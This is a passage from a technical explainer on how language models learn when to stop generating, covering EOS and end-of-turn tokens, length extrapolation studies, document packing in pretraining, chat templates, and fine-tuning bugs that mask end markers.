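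The drawback of using a separate end token for each length is that the network learns nothing about the token for a length missing from its training data, so it can't end an output there. With a single EOS token, what the network learns about ending at one length can carry over to others. The excess probability at the first position looks like a side effect of this generalization.

### Training without an end marker

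Murray and Chiang had asked why models stop too early. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* compared paired networks trained with and without EOS to test whether learning to predict the stop damages the rest of a network's output. When the researchers supplied the correct length, they set the probability of EOS to zero in the networks that had learned it.

The simplest task used strings of brackets of two kinds, correctly nested up to a maximum depth. Small LSTMs with 20 to 40 hidden units had to predict the next bracket. At a maximum depth of six, the training strings were 184 to 228 tokens long and the test strings were ten times longer. Wherever a bracket could close, a network got credit if it put more than 80% of its total probability for closing brackets on the correct kind. The researchers averaged the results over the different distances between opening and closing brackets.

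All the networks closed brackets perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. On the long strings, networks trained without EOS scored higher than networks trained with it: 0.86 versus 0.60 at depth four, 0.98 versus 0.68 at depth six, and 0.96 versus 0.68 at depth eight.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. The states formed clusters, one for each set of brackets still open, and the hidden state moved between clusters as the network processed a string. In the networks trained with EOS, the clusters were long and thin because the hidden state also moved along the cluster as the string grew longer. The researchers call these elongated clusters length manifolds. On strings longer than any in training, the states gathered at the ends of the clusters or fell outside them, and the hidden state no longer moved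 correctly between clusters.

The training data encouraged this because every string was long, so EOS appeared only after a long run of brackets and never at the many earlier points where all the brackets were closed. A network had to keep track of length to predict EOS confidently. Even the networks trained without EOS had a weaker version of this cue, because every string ended with a closing bracket, which made closing brackets more common near the maximum length. When the researchers cut a random number of tokens off the end of each training string, these networks scored a perfect 1.0 at all three depths.

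In the next task, SCAN, a model turns instructions for an imaginary robot into lists of actions. For example, "walk left twice" becomes turn left, walk, turn left, walk. In the standard test, outputs have up to 22 actions in training and up to 48 in testing. About 80% of the test items use a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions and so never appears in training. The researchers therefore added ten versions with higher cutoffs. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were exactly right in some of these versions.

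| Network | Longest training output | Trained with EOS, stops by itself | Trained with EOS, length supplied | Trained without EOS, length supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22 actions | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| LSTM | 26 actions | 61% | 71% | 83% |
| LSTM | 40 actions | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer | 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| Transformer | 26 actions | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| Transformer | 40 actions | 0% | 97% | 100% |

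With the length supplied, LSTMs trained without EOS did better than those trained with it at all eleven cutoffs, and transformers did so at nine. Transformers trained on up to 40 actions produced the right actions for 97% of the longer instructions when the length was supplied. They got none right when they had to end the outputs themselves, and nearly all of those errors were about where to stop.

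The LSTMs failed differently from the bracket networks. Once EOS became the most probable token, the hidden state stayed in a cluster that the researchers call a length attractor. When EOS was blocked, the network kept repeating its last action or produced unrelated ones. But the networks weren't simply stopping at the longest length seen in training. In one example the researchers plotted, a 48-action sequence from the 22-action test reached the attractor only at position 33.

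The difference mostly disappeared in real translation. The researchers took 500,000 German–English sentence pairs, trained on those with up to 10, 15 or 25 English tokens, and tested on longer ones. They removed the final punctuation because it would have clearly marked the ending. With the cutoff at 25 and the length supplied, LSTMs scored 20.3 BLEU when trained with EOS and 20.1 without it, while transformers scored 17.1 and 17.4. Neither kind of training was consistently better. Supplying the length helped every time. With the same cutoff, the LSTM and transformer trained with EOS scored only 16.2 and 13.3 when they stopped by themselves. The researchers suspected that ordinary sentences contain subtler signs of length, which a network learns whether or not EOS is there.

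These results all come from small models. The SCAN transformers had two layers, and two of the three tasks used artificial languages. The main effect nearly disappeared in the third task, which used natural language, so the evidence that EOS itself harms a network's output is weak outside artificial languages. The evidence that networks stop in the wrong place at lengths beyond those in training is much stronger, because this happened in all the translation and SCAN experiments.

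### Finding an end that training never marked

In the bracket plots, the states where every bracket was closed formed their own cluster, even in networks trained without EOS. A string may end at these points and no others. The researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden states to predict, at every position, whether the string could end there.

On strings of the training length, the probe was always right for both kinds of network. On strings ten times longer, its accuracy for networks trained without EOS was 92% at depth four and 100% at depths six and eight. For networks trained with EOS, it was 90% at depth four, 95% at depth six and 97% at depth eight.

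The lower figures are less impressive than they look. Under the rule that generated the strings, all brackets are closed at about one position in 8 at depth four, one in 12 at depth six and one in 16 at depth eight. If the researchers counted every position equally, a probe that always answered "no" would be right about 88%, 92% and 94% of the time at those depths. That probe could not get a perfect score, so the networks trained without EOS at depths six and eight did represent the possible ends, even in strings far longer than those they had trained on.

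They could do this without a marker because the same information helps predict the next bracket. A closing bracket is impossible when no bracket is open, so a network that predicts brackets well has to distinguish this situation from every other. A network may therefore learn where a text can end by learning how to continue it, which means that an internal sign of completion need not come from training on end markers.

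At the training lengths, the hidden states of the networks trained with EOS also perfectly separated positions where a string could end from all other positions. But EOS came only after long strings, so training did not teach these networks to stop at most of the possible ends. A network can therefore accurately represent where a string could end while its stop probability follows the lengths in its training data.

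The researchers had to give the probe labels. Without them, a network that has never seen EOS can't act on the information, and the researchers note that such a model isn't usable by itself. Being allowed to end is also different from having finished a task. A string of brackets, much like a JSON object, may end wherever all its brackets are closed, but an answer to a request for seven rivers should end only after the seventh.

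In their other experiments, the researchers found no such simple way to tell where the output ends. They speculated that a better design might track which parts of the input the output had already covered. Kumar and Sarawagi had added a rough version of this to EOS, and the phrase-based systems had enforced coverage by rule.

### Larger models

Some of these results also hold in far larger models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used exact search to find the most probable responses of LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The rate was much lower for two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, whose training examples always contained full responses. (For another 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder for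 no output.) The instructions that LLaMA answered with some text were mostly factual questions with a single answer.

Yoshida and colleagues argue that a model whose most probable output is empty is not necessarily defective. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, but some training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad output becomes the most probable one if only about 8 in 10^30 examples are bad, even for a model that has learned the data perfectly. Their measurements fit this account. As source sentences grew longer, their translation model assigned less probability to the empty output, but the probability of each real translation fell much faster.

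I find this convincing as an account of how an empty output can win, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results.

Shi and colleagues removed every English–German pair with an empty side before training, so the excess probability at the first position must have come from how their models generalized, not from empty examples in the data.

Exact search is a research tool that nobody uses to run large models in practice. With ordinary decoding, the old length problems have mostly disappeared. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) revisited Koehn and Knowles's six challenges with Llama 2 models they had fine-tuned to translate German into English. The models handled sentences of about 80 words and documents of up to 512 words well, and the researchers concluded that the beam search problem may not apply to large language models.

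*Benchmarking Arabic–Russian Machine Translation* (2026) checks length more directly, by sorting the errors in each model's 50 worst translations by type. The small translation model mT5-small had stopped too early in 48% of cases. Large language models given only a few examples in the prompt made almost no length errors, even in their worst outputs. But getting the length right is a separate skill from getting the content right, and a large model can be much better at length. The large models still lost more quality on long sentences than a specialized translation model did. Aya-Expanse, one of the large models, dropped by about 4 BLEU points between medium-length sentences and the longest fifth, while the specialized model dropped by 1.5.

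## Document boundaries in pretraining

A translation model learns from pairs of sentences, so nearly every end marker in its training data follows a complete translation. A base model learns mostly from web pages, books and program files, and the marker comes wherever one of these happens to end. What a base model learns about stopping also depends on how its trainers cut the documents into training examples.

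### From documents to training sequences

Trainers usually convert each document into tokens, append an EOS token to it, join all the documents in shuffled order into one long string, and cut the string into pieces of equal length. That length is normally the context length, the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. This is a form of packing, which means putting several documents into one training sequence. It removes the need for padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length.

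An EOS token between documents is also called a separator. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had one named "end of text". GPT-3 (2020) had a context window of 2,048 tokens, twice the size of GPT-2's. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-3, Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 2 among the many models whose trainers joined documents and then cut the combined text.

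The procedure has changed relatively little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, an American AI company, used it for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company joined documents totalling 23.8 trillion tokens, put a single EOS at the true end of each document, and cut the result into sequences of about 16,000 tokens. It moved the cuts in long documents each time the data repeated, and scattered the pieces so that one long document could not dominate several neighbouring batches.

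Ding and colleagues illustrate the cutting with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a context length of 8. Call the documents A to E, and suppose that the last token of each is its EOS. The middle column of the table shows the documents joined and cut, and the right-hand column shows them arranged by best-fit packing, the paper's alternative.

| Sequence | Joined, then cut | Best-fit packing |
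|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, tokens 1–8 | A, tokens 1–8 |
| 2 | A, tokens 9–14; B, tokens 1–2 | A, tokens 9–14; all of D |
| 3 | B, tokens 3–7; C, tokens 1–3 | all of B; one padding token |
| 4 | C, tokens 4–5; all of D; all of E | all of C; all of E |

Joining and cutting breaks A, B and C. Only A had to be broken, because it is longer than a sequence.

### What a model learns at a boundary

Training raises the stop probability wherever a document ends. Documents end at three points in sequence 4, after the last words of C, D and E.

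The model then reads the EOS and has to predict the first token of the next document. Because the documents are in random order, nothing before the separator helps, and the model can only learn how often documents open with each token. It therefore also learns to treat EOS as a sign that a new, unrelated text is about to begin, and some programs use EOS to start a text as well as to end one. *Train the Sampler You Run* (2026) describes a text generator called BD3-LM, whose software sets the first token to end-of-text before the model writes anything. Because of the same training, a model should carry on with an unrelated document if the serving software ignores EOS.

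Cutting documents still leaves one end per document, but the model has to predict many of those ends without seeing how the document began. Sequence 1 contains eight tokens of A and no end. This doesn't teach the model anything false, since A does continue at each of those points. But in sequence 2, A ends after five visible tokens, and its first eight are missing. The end of C comes after a single visible token.

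Writers usually say at the beginning what a document will cover. If a page is introduced as having five tips and is cut after the third, a model that sees only the rest cannot use the promised number to predict where the page ends. It can still learn that pages tend to end after a copyright notice. Cutting should therefore make a model rely more on surface signs of an ending and less on whether the text is complete. This is an inference from the procedure, and none of the work described here measured it directly. The effect should also be smaller now than it was for GPT-3, because joining and cutting documents makes about one cut per sequence, and lengthening sequences from 2,048 tokens to 16,000 removes almost seven-eighths of the cuts.

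Some researchers have put EOS in the middle of documents. *Refining Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models* (2024) divides each document into short pieces and closes every piece with EOS, which is also the padding token. With pieces of 64 tokens, a document of 130 tokens becomes two pieces with 63 tokens of text and an EOS each, followed by a piece with four tokens of text and 60 of padding. Only the third piece ends where the document does. The next-token loss would lead a model trained on such pieces to expect an end after 63 tokens, whatever the text was about.

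Using EOS tokens as filler can lead a model to generate too many of them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports on a model that writes in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in the positions where it is most confident first. After fine-tuning, it sometimes filled an entire block with EOS, starting at the last position and working backward. The researchers attribute this to EOS often coming last in a training block, usually next to other EOS tokens. They solved the problem by forbidding EOS and using a separate end-of-turn token to mark the end of the output.

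### Keeping documents whole

Best-fit packing cuts a document only if it is longer than the context length. It then sorts all the pieces from longest to shortest and places each one in the fullest sequence that still has room for it. In the example, the three-token document E exactly fills the space left by C, and D fills the space left by the last piece of A.

The method needs very little padding. On a collection of about a billion web pages, with sequences of 2,048 tokens, it produced 0.0024% more sequences than joining and cutting.

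Ding and colleagues trained pairs of 13-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens per model, using cut documents for one model in each pair and best-fit sequences for the other. When asked to summarize news articles in three sentences, after seeing five examples, the best-fit models stopped closer to the requested length. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the best-fit model averaged 3.13 sentences and the model trained on cut documents averaged 4.89. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, where joining and cutting breaks fewer documents, the averages were 3.23 and 3.72.

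The gap was smaller at the longer length, as one would expect if the cuts were responsible. But the comparison used only one pair of models at each length, and on a second dataset with single-sentence summaries, all four models averaged 1.02 or 1.03 sentences. The best-fit models were also better at using information in the prompt generally, so they may have written three sentences because they followed the instruction better, without having learned anything different about EOS. Ding and colleagues counted sentences and did not measure stop probabilities.

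Other trainers have adopted the method, mostly for reasons unrelated to stopping. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it for pretraining sequences of 8,192 tokens. Qwen's developers used it in mid-training, a later stage with more specialized text, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives avoiding the loss of documents' beginnings as one reason. They also discarded records of coding sessions that lacked a termination signal. In Beam's mid-training, Reflection's trainers also discarded any document too long for one sequence, so every remaining document had its beginning and end in the same sequence. When a document has to be divided, trainers can still choose where to divide it. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes dividing long texts between sentences, paragraphs or sections.

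Either kind of packing still puts unrelated documents side by side. By default, a transformer's attention lets a token in one document draw on earlier documents in the same sequence. A document mask prevents this by limiting each token's attention to its own document. Trainers often restart position numbering at each document too.

The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) calls masks typical, although its own model lets attention cross between documents in different languages so that what it learns in English can help with Korean. The evidence for masks is about general ability. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean model, compared several kinds of mask on a small test model and found that limiting attention to the same document raised the average benchmark score from 43.38% to 44.48%.

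How masks affect stopping has to be inferred. The model must learn from EOS that the preceding text no longer matters, unless a mask already prevents it from attending to that text. Restarting the position numbers probably has a larger effect, because the position number then equals the length of the document so far. This gives the model an easy cue for predicting ends by length, much like the one the bracket networks had to construct.

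A document mask also leaves the loss unchanged. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish model, warns that the model is still trained to predict the first token of each document from the last token of the one before, which it has no way to do. Beam's trainers fixed this by excluding that prediction from the loss, so their model learned where documents end, but pretraining never taught it what comes after an EOS. If the exclusion is placed one position too early, it removes the prediction of the EOS itself from the loss.

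### What EOS means to a base model

In a base model, EOS means that the page ends here. It doesn't mean that anyone's question has been answered.

A page of frequently asked questions might contain ten questions and ten answers. Each answer is complete, but only the last one comes before an EOS. If a model can't tell how far down the page it is, the best stop probability after any answer is one in ten. Given a single question as a prompt, it will answer, and nine times out of ten it will then write another question. Its stop probability is perfectly calibrated to where pages end, but the user wanted it to stop after the answer.

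The usual way of prompting a base model makes this worse. Users often put several solved examples before the real question to show the model what kind of answer they want, but the most natural continuation of a list of questions and answers is another question.

People who used GPT-3 and other early base models dealt with this by setting stop strings, which made the software cut off the output when the model generated them. If the prompt labelled its questions "Q:" and its answers "A:", the obvious stop string was "Q:", because the model would answer and then begin a new question. For one-line answers a line break was enough, and for code the string could be the word that opens the next function. This method depends on the model reliably continuing the pattern after it finishes the answer, and the person who wrote the prompt decides in advance which point in the pattern counts as the end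 of the task.

This works badly when the answer contains the string, such as a line break in the middle of a poem. It also fails if the model leaves the pattern in a way the user did not foresee.

### Adding an end marker after pretraining

Some base models were pretrained on text without separators. *Semantics of the Unwritten* (Bai, Shi et al., 2020) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Chinese version of GPT-2 whose pretraining text contained no EOS or paragraph markers. The unmodified model always wrote until it reached the length limit.

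Researchers fine-tuned a language model on 1,615 essays by primary school pupils, each ending with an EOS token. The model then ended 76.41% of the essays it generated with EOS. When the researchers also put a new end-of-paragraph token after every paragraph, the share rose to 93.07%. The perplexity of EOS at the real ends of test essays fell from 22.15 to 2.74, which means the average stop probability rose from roughly 4.5% to 36%.

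The paragraph token helps partly by reducing the number of places where an essay could end. The essays averaged 571 words but only 5.6 paragraphs. With the new token, EOS can come only at the end of a paragraph, so even a model with no other information could give it a probability of about 18% there, for a perplexity of about 5.6. The model did better than that, so it must have used other information too. Bai and colleagues found that EOS ranked higher among likely next tokens as a text approached its last paragraph. The model may have detected a conclusion, or it may only have learned how long such texts usually are.

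They also tested the smallest English GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained with EOS, on stories posted to Reddit. Before any fine-tuning, the perplexity of EOS at the end of a story was 296 when the paragraphs ran together and 103 when line breaks separated them. When a line break also followed the last paragraph, it was 26,479. The stories were the same and equally complete in all three cases, but adding the final line break made EOS about 250 times less probable. GPT-2 had presumably learned from its pretraining data the convention that more text follows a line break.

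Bai and colleagues report that fine-tuning GPT-2 on nearly 200,000 stories hardly changed this, and its perplexity on the EOS after a final line break was still 20,535. That figure is difficult to believe. The stories had about 12 paragraphs each, so about one line break in 12 came before an EOS, and a model that had learned only this frequency would have a perplexity near 12. It seems more likely that the researchers made an error in preparing or scoring the text than that the model couldn't learn this. When they replaced the line break with a new end-of-paragraph token, the same GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 2.26.

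### Separators that the loss ignored

The Chinese GPT-2 had no separators in its data. A more recent model lost the ability to stop even though every separator in its data was in the right place.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes continuing the pretraining of a partly trained model at the Chinese company Baidu on 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. The model's scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, fell from 47.27 to 25.14. The model appeared to have become worse at reasoning, which would have been odd because its mathematics scores had risen sharply.

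The researchers examined 5,545 questions whose answers came from a short fixed list, such as yes or no. The model reached the right answer more often than before, but it usually kept writing after the answer, and the scoring program, which required an exact match, marked it wrong. In one case, the model correctly concluded that a drug error had caused a man's death, answered "Yes", and then went on to write a finance forum web page about calculating expected returns.

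About 60% of the unwanted continuations contained the special token that opens a web document in the training data, so the researchers checked how the training program handled document boundaries. The end-of-sequence (EOS) token made up 0.1% of all tokens and appeared correctly between documents, but a loss mask covered it, so the model received it as input but was never trained to predict it.

The 200 billion tokens contained about 200 million separators. None of these separators pushed the stop probability up, while every other position still pushed it down. The model had stopped cleanly before continued pretraining, which failed to teach it about ends and weakened what it already knew.

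To fix the problem, Li and colleagues repeated the training with the same data and settings, changing only the mask so that EOS counted in the loss. The last three rows of the table are for the 5,545 questions.

| | Before continued pretraining | EOS masked | EOS counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on BIG-Bench Hard | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |
| Extracted answer begins with the right answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
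| Share of those that the scorer accepted | 99.82% | 37.34% | 99.69% |
| Average extra text after a right answer | 0.01 characters | 394 characters | 0.02 characters |

In the second row, both versions of the continued training reached the right answer equally often, so the mask had not affected the model's ability to solve these problems. Generating extra text after the answer had lowered its score on these questions by about 43 points. Most of the other benchmarks moved by a point or two in either direction, although one coding test rose from 32.32 to 42.07. A fault like this can easily go unnoticed if the tests don't penalize extra text.

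This is a single pair of training runs, but the change was so isolated and the effect so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. Solving a problem and stopping after the solution are separate abilities, and a model can lose one while it improves at the other. (The same thing can happen in fine-tuning, where, as *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) points out, a program that uses EOS as padding and masks all padding will mask the real ends as well.)

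The jump to a new web page suggests that the faulty model could still predict, to some extent, where a document ends. In its training data, the token that opens a page comes right after a separator. The model wrote that token after "Yes", as though the document were over, and left out only the separator. The bracket networks trained without EOS also represented possible ends that they could not mark. If this reading is right, the mask removed the signal that the software needs but left much of the underlying prediction intact.

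The repaired model left extra text after only 0.31% of its right answers. This is harder to explain, because a model that had learned from the ends of documents might be expected to answer and then write another question. Its training data included synthetic text, and some of that may have consisted of single questions with their answers, so that the document ended where the answer did. The testing program may also have contributed. Programs that test base models commonly set a stop string, such as the label of the next question, which would hide a run-on into another question but not a jump to a finance forum.

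The repaired model stopped once it had given an answer in the expected form, whether or not the answer was correct. Nine in ten of its extracted answers were at most four characters long, but only about seven in ten were correct, so at least two-thirds of its wrong answers were also that short.

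## Turn markers and chat templates in fine-tuning

A base model's EOS token marks the end of a document, but a chat assistant has to stop after each reply, even if the conversation will continue. Fine-tuning teaches it to do this with example conversations in which every message ends with a special end-of-turn token. Before the model reads a conversation, software converts it into a single text using a chat template, a fixed layout of role labels and turn markers.

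### One conversation, token by token

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on the ChatML (Chat Markup Language) template. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes ChatML as an early attempt to standardize message formatting. Each message opens with a start marker and the speaker's role (system, user or assistant) and closes with an end-of-turn marker. In an example from Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a user has written "Hello" and the assistant's reply is about to begin. The user typed only one of the prompt's seven tokens, "Hello".

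Alibaba's Qwen models use the same template with a few more line breaks, as Qwen's *Key Concepts* shows. The table shows how Qwen's version formats a user's "Hello" and the reply "Hello!", without the system message that normally comes first. The last column applies when the trainer masks everything except the assistant's reply.

| Position | Token | Who supplies it in use | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
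| 1 | start marker | software | no |
| 2 | "user" | software | no |
| 3 | line break | software | no |
| 4 | "Hello" | user | no |
| 5 | end-of-turn marker | software | no |
| 6 | line break | software | no |
| 7 | start marker | software | no |
| 8 | "assistant" | software | no |
| 9 | line break | software | no |
| 10 | "Hello" | model | yes |
| 11 | "!" | model | yes |
| 12 | end-of-turn marker | model | yes |

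In use, the software sends the model the first nine tokens, and the model writes the rest. The prompt already ends with the assistant's label, so the model doesn't have to infer whose turn it is. OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, describes the same arrangement. The application sets the role of each message, and the model generates the content and the signal that ends the turn.

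In training, the model reads all twelve tokens and predicts each one from those before it. It predicts token 12 after reading the exclamation mark, and the probability it gives the end-of-turn marker there is its stop probability. The training software labels masked tokens −100 to exclude them from the loss, so only three predictions count.

Some trainers don't mask the user's messages. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used fine-tuning program, describes counting only the assistant's messages in a conversation as an option that is off by default. Unless it is switched on, the model also learns to write role labels and users' messages, and the marker at position 5 becomes a target too. The option requires a template that marks which text belongs to the assistant. If the marked text ends one token too early, the model learns to write the reply but not to end it.

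Masking the user's turns also means the model gets no training on what follows its own end-of-turn marker. In a longer conversation, the next tokens would be a line break, a start marker and the label "user", and none of them would count toward the loss. This normally makes no difference because the software has already stopped generating text by then.

### A rare but regular target

A reply of 200 tokens has 201 targets, and the end-of-turn marker is one of them, or about 0.5%. Longer replies make the share even smaller. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses. The responses averaged about 685 tokens, so roughly one target in 700 was an end. (The researchers also trimmed texts longer than 2,048 tokens. The 200 articles they took from the website wikiHow averaged 1,811 tokens, so some of the longest examples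 presumably lost their end marker altogether.)

Because the marker is such a small share of the targets, errors in stopping barely change the average loss. Suppose one model gives the marker a probability of 0.9 at the end of a 200-token reply and another gives it 0.2. The second model's loss on that target is higher by log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. Averaged over all 201 targets, the difference is 0.0075, which someone watching the training loss would probably not notice.

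The marker is still easy to learn because the same token closes every reply in fine-tuning data, whereas web pages end in many different ways. Telling a complete answer from a completed part of one, such as a paragraph, remains difficult.

### Why designers added a token

A new turn marker is not strictly necessary, and some trainers have reused the base model's existing EOS token. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that Llama 2's chat models used the ordinary beginning and end tokens to separate messages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes another template that closes the user's message with EOS.

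Zhou and colleagues put a new end-of-turn token after every message. It halts generation just as EOS does, but they kept it separate because EOS may have acquired other meanings in pretraining.

One such meaning is that unrelated text comes next, but in a conversation the next message usually depends on the last. Training on web text also affects when a model predicts EOS. GPT-2, for example, gave it a very low probability after a final line break. A new token starts without these associations. The argument is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not train a second model with EOS for comparison, so they didn't show how much difference the new token made.

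A format with two tokens can also distinguish the end of a turn from the end of a document. In Qwen's full example of a conversation, each message ends with an end-of-turn marker, and a separate end-of-text token follows the last message. Much serving software doesn't make this distinction. Qwen's developers explain that their models have no true EOS, but most programs use EOS as the signal to stop, so they supply the end-of-turn token wherever a program requires an EOS token.

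Tool use also requires a format that can end a message without ending the turn. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) points out that a model may have to write several messages in a single turn and send them to different places, such as a search request to a program and then an answer to the user.

### Several kinds of end

The Llama 3 family has three end tokens. Meta says only the base models generate the end-of-text token. The chat models end a turn with an end-of-turn token, and they can end a tool call with an end-of-message token, which signals the software to run the tool and return the result.

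Meta defines the end-of-turn token as marking the point where the model "has determined that it has finished interacting with the user message", but Meta's own examples don't always fit this definition. In one, a user asks for the weather in San Francisco and the model writes a request to a weather function. The model should end this request with the end-of-message token if the system message contains the line "Environment: ipython", and with the end-of-turn token if it doesn't. The user still doesn't have the weather in either case, so the choice of token depends on that line rather than on the state of the task.

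OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a format called harmony, for which OpenAI describes three end tokens. The "end" token closes a message but is not a stop token, so the model may go on to write another message. The two stop tokens are "return", which means that the final answer is complete, and "call", which means that the model is requesting a tool.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks what 2 + 2 is. The model writes a short reasoning message that closes with "end", then an answer that closes with "return". Before the user's next question, about 9 / 2, the software drops the reasoning and replaces the old "return" with "end", so the history contains no "return". A model that copied how earlier replies ended would write "end" and keep generating. It has to learn to write "return" from training, where OpenAI recommends ending the example with that token.

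Each gpt-oss message also begins with a channel label: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most tool requests and some notes to the user, or "final" for the answer. A message labelled "final" naturally ends with "return", so the label partly determines, before the answer begins, that the model will stop after that message. The model still has to predict where the message should end.

### How a new token gets its meaning

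Every token in the vocabulary has two lists of numbers. The model uses one to represent the token when it appears in the input, and multiplies the other by its hidden state to score the token as a possible next one. Some models use the same list for both. When programmers add an end-of-turn token, they have to choose starting values for its lists.

A common choice is the average of the existing rows. If the V existing tokens have scores s_1 to s_V, the new token's score is their mean, m, and its probability is

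e^m / (e^s_1 + e^s_2 + … + e^s_V + e^m).

The average of the exponentials can't be smaller than the exponential of the average, so this probability is at most 1/(V + 1). With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, the stop probability starts below one in 128,000 at every position, even when the reply is complete.

Training then moves the new scoring row. In plain gradient descent, an end-of-turn target pulls the row toward the hidden state at that position with a strength of 1 − h, where h is the stop probability there. Every other target pushes the row away from its own hidden state with a strength of h. At first, the single end-of-turn target in a 200-token reply has by far the larger effect, because it pulls with a strength of almost 1, while the other 200 targets together push with at most 200/128,000, or about 0.0016. The pushes grow if the model starts to give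 the marker a high probability in the wrong places.

Fine-tuning moves the end-of-turn token's row in the output matrix toward whatever the hidden states at the ends of replies have in common. The shared feature may be an estimate that the request has been met, or only the signs of a closing sentence.

*Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), a study of training models with people's eye movements, covers both situations that trainers face. Llama 3's chat model already had turn markers, but for the base model, the researchers added ChatML's markers to the embedding layer and trained them along with everything else.

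A model can become unable to stop if the scoring row for its new end-of-turn token isn't trained. Many people save memory by using LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains only small added matrices. If the new row is also frozen at the exact average of the other rows, its score always equals the mean of the other scores. Some other token always scores at least as high, so greedy decoding will practically never choose the end-of-turn token, whatever the rest of the network learns. Someone who uses LoRA to add a template to a base model has to keep the rows for the new tokens trainable.

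### When padding hides the end

Bugs in fine-tuning software have repeatedly removed the end marker from training. Reports of these bugs aren't controlled experiments, but they show what happens to a model's output when training examples contain complete replies and nothing teaches the model to stop after them.

When a fine-tuned model doesn't learn to predict EOS, the usual cause is the handling of padding, which the loss should ignore. If a model has no padding token, the software often uses EOS instead, as Hugging Face's fine-tuning program does by default. This is harmless if the software masks padding by position. But if it masks every token with the padding token's ID, it also masks the real EOS. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that using the same ID for both can stop a model from predicting EOS properly.

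The forum post *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation* describes a typical case. The poster had fine-tuned distilgpt2, a small version of GPT-2, on texts that contained EOS tokens. The loss fell steadily, but the model always generated text until it reached the maximum length. The poster traced this to the program that assembles the training batches, which masks the padding token. The falling loss didn't reveal the problem because masked targets add nothing to it.

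Clay-Atlas' *mistral sft trainer cannot generate eos token* (2024), a programmer's blog post, describes a similar failure in OpenHermes, a version of Mistral already tuned for chat. After further fine-tuning, the model did not produce the end-of-turn marker in any test. If the padding was responsible, the extra training had suppressed an ending the model had already learned. The Baidu model whose trainers masked its separators lost its ability to stop in much the same way.

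The marker can also be missing from the data. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, a report to the developers of Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, vwxyzjn noted that some fine-tuned models never learned to stop, mainly because the program might not add an EOS token to the end of a training example. The model then had no end marker to learn from. Clay-Atlas also lists a missing end symbol as a possible cause, so failure to stop doesn't by itself show which of the two problems a model has.

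Using EOS as the padding token doesn't always have this effect either. In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 asked why a published model still seemed to end its turns even though its training recipe padded with EOS. One possible explanation, which the post doesn't confirm, is packing, since a sequence filled with conversations needs no padding and the software may then skip the masking step.

Counting the padding in the loss creates the opposite problem. If a 200-token reply is padded with EOS to 500 tokens, 300 of the 500 targets are EOS. In the forum discussion *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?*, one participant expected this mostly to raise the probability of EOS after another EOS, because 299 of the 300 occur there. But they had seen reports of models trained this way that predicted EOS far too often, or predicted nothing else. The proposed solution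 was to count only the first EOS in each example.

These failures suggest that a model doesn't learn to stop just by reading complete answers. If an internal estimate of completion were enough, the fine-tuned distilgpt2 should have stopped at least occasionally. But the evidence is limited because the posters looked only at outputs, not stop probabilities. Under greedy decoding, a stop probability of 0.3 gives the same output as zero if another token has 0.4. The faulty training may also have suppressed a tendency to stop that the model already had.

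### When the software waits for another token

Another fault did not involve the model's training. When Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, the chat models ended their messages with the end-of-turn token, but the file specifying when the serving software should stop listed only the end-of-text token. Meta's documentation similarly described end-of-text as the token on which Llama 3 would stop generating, and end-of-turn as only marking the end of a message.

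In *Not stopping after first generation*, Techinix posted the output of a model that continued past its first answer. Given a prompt with five examples, the model answered in the desired format and wrote its end-of-turn marker. The software kept generating tokens, so the model began another assistant message, in which it apologized for a mistake and offered a corrected answer. It then thanked the user for the correction, although the user had not replied. Later messages included "Waiting...", "Still waiting..." and "It seems we've reached a stalemate!", and the last complete one was "You too! Bye for now!" The model ended all twenty complete messages in the output with the correct marker.

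Techinix noted that the base version didn't behave like this. That fits the explanation, because base models generate end-of-text, the token the software was waiting for.

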